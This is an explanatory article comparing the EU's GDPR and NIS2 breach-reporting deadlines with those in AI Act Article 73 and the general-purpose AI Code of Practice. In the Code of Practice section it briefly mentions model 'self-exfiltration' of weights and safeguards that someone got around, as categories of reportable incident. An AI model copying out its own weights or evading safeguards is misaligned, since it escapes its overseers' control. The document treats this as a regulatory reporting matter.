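# GDPR and NIS2 incident deadlines as models for reporting serious AI incidents in the EU

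## How the GDPR and NIS2 deadlines work

European Union law requires many organisations to report serious problems with their data or computer systems to a public authority within a fixed time. The best-known deadlines are in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the *NIS 2 directive* (2022), or NIS2. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. NIS2, a cybersecurity law, requires a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The EU has since set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents in the AI Act and in a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The older laws are a natural place to look for models for these newer rules.

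Under both laws, an authority can do most with a report in the first hours after an incident, when the organisation knows least. The authority can still warn others or advise on containing the damage, but it may take weeks of forensic work to find out how an intruder got in and which files they copied. Waiting for the full facts would make the report too late to help contain the incident, while demanding them at once would produce guesses and occupy the people who should be restoring the systems. The preamble to NIS2 presents reporting in several stages as a balance between speed, which limits the spread of an incident, and depth, which lets whole sectors learn from it. It also says that member states should ensure that reporting does not pull staff away from handling the incident.

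### The GDPR: one deadline, with supplements

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report personal data breaches. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sorts breaches in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) by whether the data lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If ransomware encrypts the only copy of a customer database, the loss of availability makes it a breach, even if the attacker never reads the data. A cyberattack that affects no personal data is not a breach under the GDPR, however much damage it does.

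The controller must notify the authority of a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB's example of a breach that need not be reported is the loss of a securely encrypted mobile device when the controller still holds the key and has another copy of the data. If the key leaks later, the risk changes and the controller may have to notify the authority. Under Article 34, the controller must also inform the people whose data it is without undue delay, but only if the breach is likely to cause them a high risk.

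The 72-hour period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Article 33 does not define awareness, so the EDPB's interpretation is influential. Under that interpretation, a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, so suspicion alone is not enough. The controller may conduct a short investigation after a first alert and is not considered aware during that time.

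In one of the EDPB's examples, a customer receives an email that impersonates a company and contains true details about his use of its service. The email only suggests an intrusion, so the company becomes aware of the breach once it has investigated and found an intruder in its network and evidence of access to personal data. If a third party instead sends the company proof of having received somebody else's data, the company is aware at once because there is nothing left to establish. A controller that loses a USB stick with unencrypted data also becomes aware as soon as it notices that the stick is missing, because it knows that it has lost the data even if it may never learn whether a stranger read the files.

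This reading lets a controller delay the deadline by investigating slowly, because the 72 hours start only when the investigation produces an answer. The EDPB tries to prevent this by giving controllers duties that apply before they are considered aware of a breach. They must have the technical means to detect breaches promptly, and they should start investigating as soon as possible and, in most cases, finish soon after the first alert. A controller that fails to act on an alert may be found in violation of Article 33 if it turns out that a breach occurred. However, the guidelines set no limit in hours for a "short" investigation, so the effective time limit from first alert to report is 72 hours plus a period of uncertain length.

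Contractors add another such period. Many controllers use an outside company, which the GDPR calls a processor, to handle their data. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and need not assess the risk first. In principle, the controller becomes aware only when the processor informs it. The GDPR sets no number of hours for this step either, and the EDPB recommends that processors notify the controller promptly and send the details later.

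The EDPB refers to Regulation 1182/71, a 1971 law on time limits in EU legislation, for how to count the hours. The count excludes the hour in which the event falls but includes Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A controller that becomes aware of a breach at 16:30 on a Friday therefore starts counting at 17:00 and has until 17:00 on Monday. A period set in days, weeks or months that would end on a weekend or public holiday is extended to the end of the next working day, but a period set in hours is not. The regulation also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. Its wording doesn't make clear whether 72 hours is such a period, so a cautious controller will assume that it is not.

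By the deadline the controller must:

- describe the breach, where possible with the approximate number and kinds of people and records involved;
- name a contact, such as its data protection officer;
- set out the likely consequences;
- describe what it has done or plans to do about them.

A controller can notify with approximate numbers, and the EDPB does not accept a lack of precise ones as a reason to delay. Article 33(4) lets the controller supply missing information "in phases", without undue further delay, and the EDPB expects the authority to agree with the controller how and when to provide it. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. For example, a controller that reports a lost USB stick and then finds it misfiled in its offices asks the authority to amend the notification.

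The 72-hour deadline applies only "where feasible", and a controller that misses it must give its reasons with the late report. The EDPB accepts that a controller that suffers a series of similar breaches may need longer to establish their extent and may then report them together, though it does not want late notification to become routine. The authority can fine a controller up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to notify, and can impose a separate penalty for the poor security that allowed the breach.

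### NIS2: a fixed sequence

NIS2 applies to "essential" and "important" entities, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and search engines. They report to their national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to another competent authority. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state must write these duties into its own law.

The duty covers significant incidents, which are those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services or financial loss to it, or considerable damage to other people or companies. Because potential harm counts, an organisation that finds an intruder in a critical system may have to report even though everything still works. Under the GDPR, the security failure must already have affected personal data. Article 23 requires a series of reports.

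| Report | Due | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of awareness | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | Within 72 hours of awareness | Updates to the early warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available technical traces of the attack |
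| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or authority asks for one | Relevant changes in the situation |
| Final report | Within one month of the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, countermeasures taken and under way, and any cross-border impact |
| Progress report | In place of the final report, if the incident is still running when that falls due | The state of the incident; the final report follows within one month of the organisation's handling of it |

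According to the directive's preamble, the early warning should contain only the information needed to make the CSIRT aware of the incident and to let the organisation ask for help. The final report is due one month after the incident notification, so an organisation that uses all its time will deliver it about a month and three days after learning of the incident. Providers of trust services, such as electronic signatures, have less time because they must submit the incident notification itself within 24 hours when an incident affects those services.

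Under NIS2, the CSIRT or authority must reply to the organisation without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. The reply includes initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT also provides further technical support on request. If the incident looks criminal, the CSIRT or authority gives guidance on reporting it to the police. Article 33 of the GDPR sets no deadline for the data protection authority's reply.

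NIS2 also provides that "the mere act of notification" does not increase the organisation's liability. This protection covers only the act of reporting, so the organisation remains answerable for any security failings that the report reveals. It still addresses a real worry about reporting. Article 33 of the GDPR has no equivalent, and the GDPR's preamble states that a notification may lead the authority to intervene.

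The laws differ more in structure than in speed. The GDPR has one deadline, and the controller may add information afterwards. NIS2 uses staged reporting, which requires several reports on one incident, each due at a set time and fuller than the one before. A controller that knows everything by the second day can send a single GDPR notification, but an organisation in the same position under NIS2 must still submit a final report with a root cause. The CSIRT can therefore count on receiving an analysis, while a data protection authority may have to ask for one. Both laws start the deadline at awareness, which Article 23 of NIS2 doesn't define. Unlike the AI Act, neither shortens the deadline for more serious kinds of harm.

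### The deadlines in practice

Notifications rose quickly in the GDPR's early years. CookieLawInfo (2021) cites an analysis by the law firm Linklaters that found an average increase of 66% over the regulation's first year. The rise may reflect more breaches, more controllers obeying the rule, or more controllers reporting trivial incidents to be safe. The incentives favour over-reporting, since controllers face no penalty for a false alarm but can be fined for failing to report.

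Late notification can also lead to a fine. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to report a breach promptly and to document it. CookieLawInfo describes this as the first fine on a US technology company in a cross-border GDPR case. The amount was far below the €10 million that the GDPR allows for this kind of violation.

Under NIS2, national contact points send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised totals every three months. ENISA then briefs the member states' cooperation group and the network of CSIRTs every six months. Article 23 does not require anyone to publish these totals.

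The overlap between the two laws may also lead to under-reporting. If ransomware cripples a cloud provider and exposes its own customers' personal data, the provider must send the CSIRT an early warning within 24 hours, then notify both the CSIRT and the data protection authority within 72 hours, quite possibly on different forms. A slide presentation among the papers of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, argues that this duplication may discourage companies from reporting at all and that it leaves authorities with data they cannot compare. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how many incidents go unreported.

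### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing part of this system through the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws. The new GDPR deadline would be 96 hours, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Controllers would have to notify only breaches likely to cause a high risk. They would do so through a single EU portal, using templates drafted by the EDPB, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. ENISA would run the portal. The NIS2 deadlines would stay the same, according to security company Bright Defense's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

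The new threshold matters more than the extra day, which would give controllers time to check their facts. Today, a controller that thinks a breach poses some risk, but not a high one, must notify the authority, which can disagree and order the controller to inform the people affected. Under the proposal, the controller would notify the authority only after concluding that the risk is high, when Article 34 already requires it to inform those people. The authority would no longer see the borderline cases, where a second opinion is most useful. The EDPB's guidelines list such advice among the benefits of notification.

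The EDPB still supports the change. In February 2026 it issued a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. They opposed the bill's new definition of personal data, but *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* records that they backed the higher threshold for breach notification and the longer deadline. According to Bright Defense, they reasoned that the changes could cut administrative work significantly without reducing the protection of personal data. Since the EDPB consists of the authorities that receive the notifications, its support suggests that many of today's notifications are of little use to them.

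The GDPR and NIS2 currently share a 72-hour deadline. Under the reform's longer deadline, a company hit by a single attack could owe reports at 24, 72 and 96 hours. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper by DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, welcomes the portal but argues that mismatched timelines force companies to file premature updates. It calls for a single reporting template and a fix for the timelines.

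The portal has met much more resistance than the deadline. Its supporters use the slogan "report once, share many", meaning that a company would file one report and the portal would pass it to each authority that needs it. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note dated 1 June, records that several governments feared the portal would add complexity during an incident and create risks to information systems and national security. Many also complained that the Commission had not provided an impact assessment for the bill.

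In a joint paper, which a government cites in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that a portal does not solve the problem of differing reporting rules. They preferred to harmonise the rules and set up an information point. Another paper at the Council of the EU says this would be an ENISA website that explains when, where and how to report and directs companies to the right national form, while reports still go straight to the member states. This offers much less than "report once", but it avoids collecting every country's incident reports in one place.

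The governments moved most of the way towards this alternative. Under a compromise from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, ENISA would run only the information point, and each country would have its own entry point, compatible with the others. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that more than a dozen member states supported it. An agreement was due in late June but was delayed when eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

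The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Its position would replace the EU portal with national entry points and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council accepts the 96-hour deadline. It also proposes to revise which breaches controllers must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The same article warns against confusing less bureaucracy with fewer safeguards.

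Parliament has been slower. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, covered in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members on the GDPR and online privacy alone (*Ranking*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 22 October) reported that Parliament still had no agreed position and that talks with the Council could not begin without one. Until the two reach a deal and the new law applies, the limit remains 72 hours. Bright Defense says the duty to report through the Commission's portal would start later still, 18 months after the law enters into force, or 24 if the system is not ready.

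The portal in the Commission's proposal would not take reports under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the regimes the portal would cover: the GDPR, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products, the directive on critical entities, and the EU's rules on financial-sector resilience (DORA) and electronic identification (eIDAS). DIGITALEUROPE has asked legislators to add the AI Act to that list. Unless they do, a company whose AI system fails and leaks personal data would report the leak through the portal and the AI incident somewhere else.

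## AI Act Article 73: deadlines set by the kind of harm

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running electricity networks. They also include certain AI systems in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

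The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, in the country where the incident occurred. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider that does not know where the incident occurred reports in the country where the deployer (the organisation using the system) has its business location.

A deployer will often notice an incident before the provider. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The GDPR sets no such time limit for a processor that discovers a breach.

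### Which incidents count

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

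An incident is reportable under Article 73 only if harm has occurred. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that might have led, or might still lead, to harm, but the final definition leaves these out. If an AI system nearly shuts down a waterworks and an engineer stops it in time, Article 73 requires no report. NIS2 may still require one from the waterworks, because it covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption.

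Indirect harm also counts. The European Commission proposes testing for it by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. For example, if a doctor gives the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a medical scan, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The Commission's draft excludes harm from unexpected use or user error if the provider could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

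Fundamental rights are the hardest category to define because Article 3(49) does not require the infringement to be serious. The draft guidance adds a threshold by making infringements reportable only if they interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that without such a threshold, authorities would receive many reports that call for no action. However, the draft's examples of indirect harm include a single person who is refused a loan after a credit-scoring error, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold.

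### Two, ten or fifteen days

The deadlines closely resemble those in Article 87 of the Medical Devices Regulation (2017), which requires manufacturers to report serious incidents involving devices such as pacemakers and infusion pumps.

| Latest first report, counted from awareness | AI Act Article 73 | Medical Devices Regulation Article 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | A widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A serious public health threat |
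| 10 days | A death | A death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident | Any other serious incident |

These deadlines are outer limits. In the 15-day category, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its recruitment software has rejected almost every applicant from one ethnic group. If its engineers find on 5 March that the software probably caused this, the report is due at once. If they are still unsure on 16 March, the provider must report anyway, because the 15 days have run out.

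That is the natural reading of "in any event", which introduces the 15 days, but the wording allows another. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore argue that it isn't aware of one until it has found the causal link. The 15-day limit would then add little, since the provider would already have to report immediately after finding the link. The draft guidance repeats the limits without defining awareness.

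The rule for deaths allows less delay. The provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal relationship or "as soon as it suspects" one. Under the EDPB's reading of the GDPR, by contrast, suspicion alone does not make a controller aware of a breach.

The two-day rule contains no reference to a causal link. It requires a report of a widespread infringement immediately, and at the latest two days after awareness. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests. Either the actual or likely harm must be in at least two member states besides the one where the breach originated or the responsible company is based, or one operator must commit similar breaches in at least three member states at the same time. Under the draft guidance, the event must also be a serious incident. Discriminatory recruitment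 software could therefore move from the 15-day limit to the two-day limit if employers in three countries use it.

The two-day deadline covers infrastructure damage only if it is irreversible. The draft's examples include the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a substation that would take years to replace. Providers may be unable to tell within two days whether damage is irreversible, so the Commission wants them to send an initial report if they are unsure.

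A limit in days can also be longer than it looks. If the 1971 regulation on EU time limits applies, a provider that learns of an incident on a Friday could have until the end of Tuesday to report it, because of the regulation's allowances for weekends and working days. The provider must still report immediately if it can. Under NIS2, an operator that learns of the same incident that Friday must send its early warning by Saturday.

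### After the first report

Article 73(5) allows the provider to submit an incomplete initial report, "followed by a complete report", where this is necessary to report on time. This resembles the GDPR's permission to supply information in phases. Unlike NIS2, the Act does not require staged reports. A provider that can submit a complete report at the start has to submit only one, and the Act sets no deadline for completing an incomplete one, so an authority that wants a root cause by a particular day will have to ask for it.

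The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes, modified log files and overwritten training data as changes to consider. Neither Article 33 of the GDPR nor Article 23 of NIS2 has such a ban, and the victim of a cyberattack may need to change its systems at once to keep the intruder out. The ban does not require the provider to wait for permission, so a provider that wants to install a fix quickly has a reason to contact the authority early.

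The authority then has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures under the EU's general market surveillance law. These can include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. The seven days run even if the report is incomplete, so the authority may have to decide with limited information. It must also tell the Commission immediately about any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. The authority's deadline concerns the product, and Article 73 offers providers nothing comparable to the CSIRT's reply under NIS2, which is meant to help the organisation that reported.

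The Commission has also drafted a form for these reports. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the form as having five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system.

### Where the deadlines came from

Article 73 resembles the Medical Devices Regulation in more than its deadlines. Article 87 of that regulation also requires a report immediately after the manufacturer establishes a causal relationship, or a reasonable possibility of one, and within 15 days in any case. It sets the same lower threshold of suspicion for deaths and also lets manufacturers send an incomplete report first. Article 89 bans altering the device before informing the authorities, in almost the same words as the AI Act. Passages this similar are very unlikely to have been written independently.

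The medical device rules also explain why the AI Act allows more time to report a death than a power failure. Their two-day limit covers serious public health threats, which are events that could put people at imminent risk and may need prompt action, so it is meant for danger that may still be spreading. The AI Act applies the two-day limit to infrastructure failures and widespread infringements instead. The substitution is imperfect, because knowing that damage is irreversible does little to show whether a quick warning could prevent more of it. The definition of a widespread infringement closely follows one in the EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer protection authorities.

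The drafters copied only some of the rules in medical device law. They left out the requirements that a manufacturer report an incident even when it is unsure whether the incident is reportable, and that it submit a final report on its investigation. Article 73 also sets a 15-day deadline for all serious injuries, while medical device law sets a ten-day deadline for unanticipated ones.

The limits entered the AI Act at different times. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints the Commission's 2021 proposal beside the amendments Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The Commission's version put the reporting duty in Article 62 and set a single outer limit of 15 days. The Council's position of December 2022 kept that limit and moved infringements of fundamental rights into the definition of a serious incident.

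Parliament's Amendment 578 would have replaced the 15-day deadline with a requirement to notify "without undue delay" and at most 72 hours after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The Commission had written "immediately", so Parliament changed both the phrase and the time limit to those in the GDPR, but it did not adopt the GDPR's qualification "where feasible".

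The final law restored "immediately" and the 15 days. Negotiators appear to have added the two-day and ten-day limits during the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023, since the limits were not in the Commission, Council or Parliament versions. They may have been a compromise that required the fastest reports for only a few kinds of incident, but the published texts do not explain the choice.

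The final law kept other parts of Parliament's version. Amendment 581 introduced the authority's seven-day deadline, and Amendment 582 widened the Commission's exemption for overlapping duties, which had covered only banks and medical devices. The final law requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of serious incidents, whereas Amendment 583 would have had them inform the AI Office once a year.

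Parliament's 72 hours may well have come from the GDPR, which uses the same phrase, but the amendments to Article 62 carry no justifications and cite neither the GDPR nor NIS2. The number did not become law. The Act still shares two general features with those older laws, a period that starts at awareness and permission to complete a report later. Medical device law has both features too, so they are poor evidence of borrowing from the GDPR or NIS2.

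The European Commission acknowledges a source most clearly in a footnote to its draft, where it states that its list of serious harms to health is "inspired by" guidance on the Medical Devices Regulation. The list includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation and surgery to prevent permanent impairment. The Commission also cites NIS2 several times, but it does so to compare definitions and deal with overlapping duties.

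### Overlap with NIS2 and other laws

Article 73(9) limits AI Act reporting to infringements of fundamental rights for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Article 73(10) sets a similar rule for medical devices, whose manufacturers continue to report deaths and injuries under medical device law, which Article 73 resembles.

The draft guidance treats NIS2 as equivalent to Article 73 for AI systems used in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If an AI system causes a blackout, the electricity company reports it under NIS2, and Article 73 requires no report of the disruption. But if a system that decides whom to disconnect during shortages systematically cuts off low-income areas, the provider must report the discrimination under the AI Act. The draft takes the same approach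 to the critical entities directive, which requires notification within 24 hours, and to DORA, the financial-sector law, for credit-scoring and insurance systems.

Under this reading, the two-day limit for infrastructure would no longer cover the systems most likely to disrupt a power grid or waterworks. The reading is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the draft, which treats a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act as well, if an AI system caused it and the damage is irreversible. The two are compatible only if such an event counts as a serious incident that the provider need not report.

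Article 73(9) exempts providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules, but the draft exempts whole categories of system. A software company that supplies an electricity network may have no duties under NIS2 even though its customer does. The CSIRT would then receive the customer's account of the blackout, but the company that built the AI system, which probably understands the failure best, would not have to report it. The exemption would fit the wording of Article 73(9) better if it applied only to providers that NIS2 covers.

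The draft notes a possible overlap with the GDPR's breach notifications and leaves it for later. An exemption would probably do little to reduce this overlap, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and Article 73(9) keeps the duty to report fundamental-rights incidents. A large leak caused by a high-risk system could therefore require reports under both laws.

### Draft guidance and postponed rules

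The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September and invited comments, including examples of overlap with other regimes, until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, listed incident reporting among the topics on which the Commission would develop guidance during 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the 2026 changes to the Act, still lists the final guidance as unpublished.

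Legislators postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The regulation does not amend Article 73, which is in a different chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

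As a result, sources disagree on whether the duty to report already applies. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as having applied to AI systems in Annex I products since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it starts with the postponed rules in 2027 and 2028.

The central bank's reading better describes what providers have to do. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The revised Article 111 also exempts systems placed on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is therefore hard to identify a provider that must file a report under Article 73 today, even if the article is formally in force.

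The 2026 regulation also redirects some future reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will generally report there, as will providers of high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days stay the same. The regulation removes industrial machinery from Article 73, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

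Coverage will grow slowly even after the new dates. The exemption for older systems extends to new copies of the same model, so a company could sell recruitment software first released in 2027 for years without coming under Article 73, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

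## The Code of Practice: initial, intermediate and final reports

The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 55* requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations), though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

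Recital 115 of the EU AI Act applies the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so an accident inside a laboratory before release could count. But the phrase "without undue delay" gives providers little help in deciding exactly when to report. The GDPR uses the same phrase and adds a 72-hour deadline. The European Commission expressly excluded reports under Article 55 from its draft guidance on Article 73, so that doesn't help either. Only the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives specific time limits.

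The Code is voluntary. Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that this code is adequate (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). For companies that sign, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

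The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it is not a complete defence. A missed deadline does not automatically break the law either, because the Commission would still have to show that the provider reported with undue delay. A provider that had accepted the deadline would find that hard to dispute. The duty to report has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

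The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. That chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so it has no practical effect on many of the 21. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but must still meet the Act's requirements (Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A provider outside the Code has no fixed deadline but must report "without undue delay".

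### What Commitment 9 requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the reporting duties in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter. The AI Office chose Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts to lead the drafting.

Evidence about a model's part in an incident is often scattered across several companies and may be overwritten before the provider hears of the harm. Providers therefore agree to monitor for incidents through sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems. They must keep the resulting documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later.

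When a serious incident occurs, the provider must record and report nine items to the best of its knowledge:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximation;
2. the harm, and the victim or group affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
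7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any connected patterns from the provider's monitoring of the model, such as data on near misses.

The initial report must contain items 1 to 7. The root cause and the wider patterns, which usually take longest to establish, can follow in a later report. If the provider doesn't yet know one of the first seven items, it files the report anyway and notes what is missing.

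The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm, as it does under Article 73.

| Harm | Code of Practice | AI Act Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

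The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The Code's glossary covers both an intruder who takes the weights out of secure storage and a model that takes them out itself ("self-exfiltration").

The category fits awkwardly with the Act, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches among its harms. The Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so a provider could argue that a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone is not a serious incident. This argument is weak for a signatory, because accepting it would defeat most of the purpose of the five-day deadline, but it is much stronger for a company that has not signed the Code.

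The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, which can be long after it learns of the incident itself. A provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. All four limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the glossary does not define. A controller that misses the GDPR's 72-hour deadline must explain why, but Commitment 9 does not require a late provider to give reasons.

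After the initial report, the provider must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must submit a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolution. An incident is "resolved" once the provider has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks connected with it. The provider initially decides whether it has met this test, and it can do so before it has found the root cause. If it never resolves the incident, it must keep submitting intermediate reports indefinitely and the deadline for the final report never starts to run.

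The Code combines severity-based deadlines like those in Article 73 with staged reporting like that in NIS2. Its deadlines are longer than NIS2's at each stage. NIS2 requires a first message within 24 hours, while the Code allows between two and fifteen days. The second NIS2 report is due at 72 hours, while the Code's may come four weeks after the first. For a long-running incident, NIS2 requires a final report within a month of the organisation handling it, and the Code allows about twice as long. The Code is stricter only in requiring intermediate reports routinely rather than at the authority's request.

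The difference in speed is partly due to what the first report must contain. An NIS2 early warning can be a few lines long. The Code's initial report must describe the chain of events and the evidence, so it is closer to the NIS2 notification due within 72 hours. The Code has no equivalent of the early warning, but a provider can telephone the AI Office, and its general commitment to report without undue delay may sometimes require it to do so.

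### From "undue delay" to fixed deadlines

Independent experts wrote the first draft of the Code, which the Commission published on 14 November 2024 (the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024)). It already included procedures for reporting serious incidents (A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024)), but the fixed deadlines came later.

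| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Without undue delay | Immediately, and within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Harm with a 10-day limit | None | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | Death |
| Later reports | Updates where appropriate | Every 4 weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | Every 4 weeks, then within 60 days of resolution |
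| Retention of documents | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a delay was undue would depend on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. Providers that suspected their model was involved would investigate, and report once they had confirmed it. They would also concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, which in effect gave infringements of fundamental rights lower priority.

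That draft also allowed a provider that had already reported an incident "via another framework, such as NIS2" to send the AI Office the same report. The drafters therefore had NIS2 in mind as a source of reusable reports, not as a model for the Code's deadlines. The reporting commitments in the third draft and the final Code omit this option.

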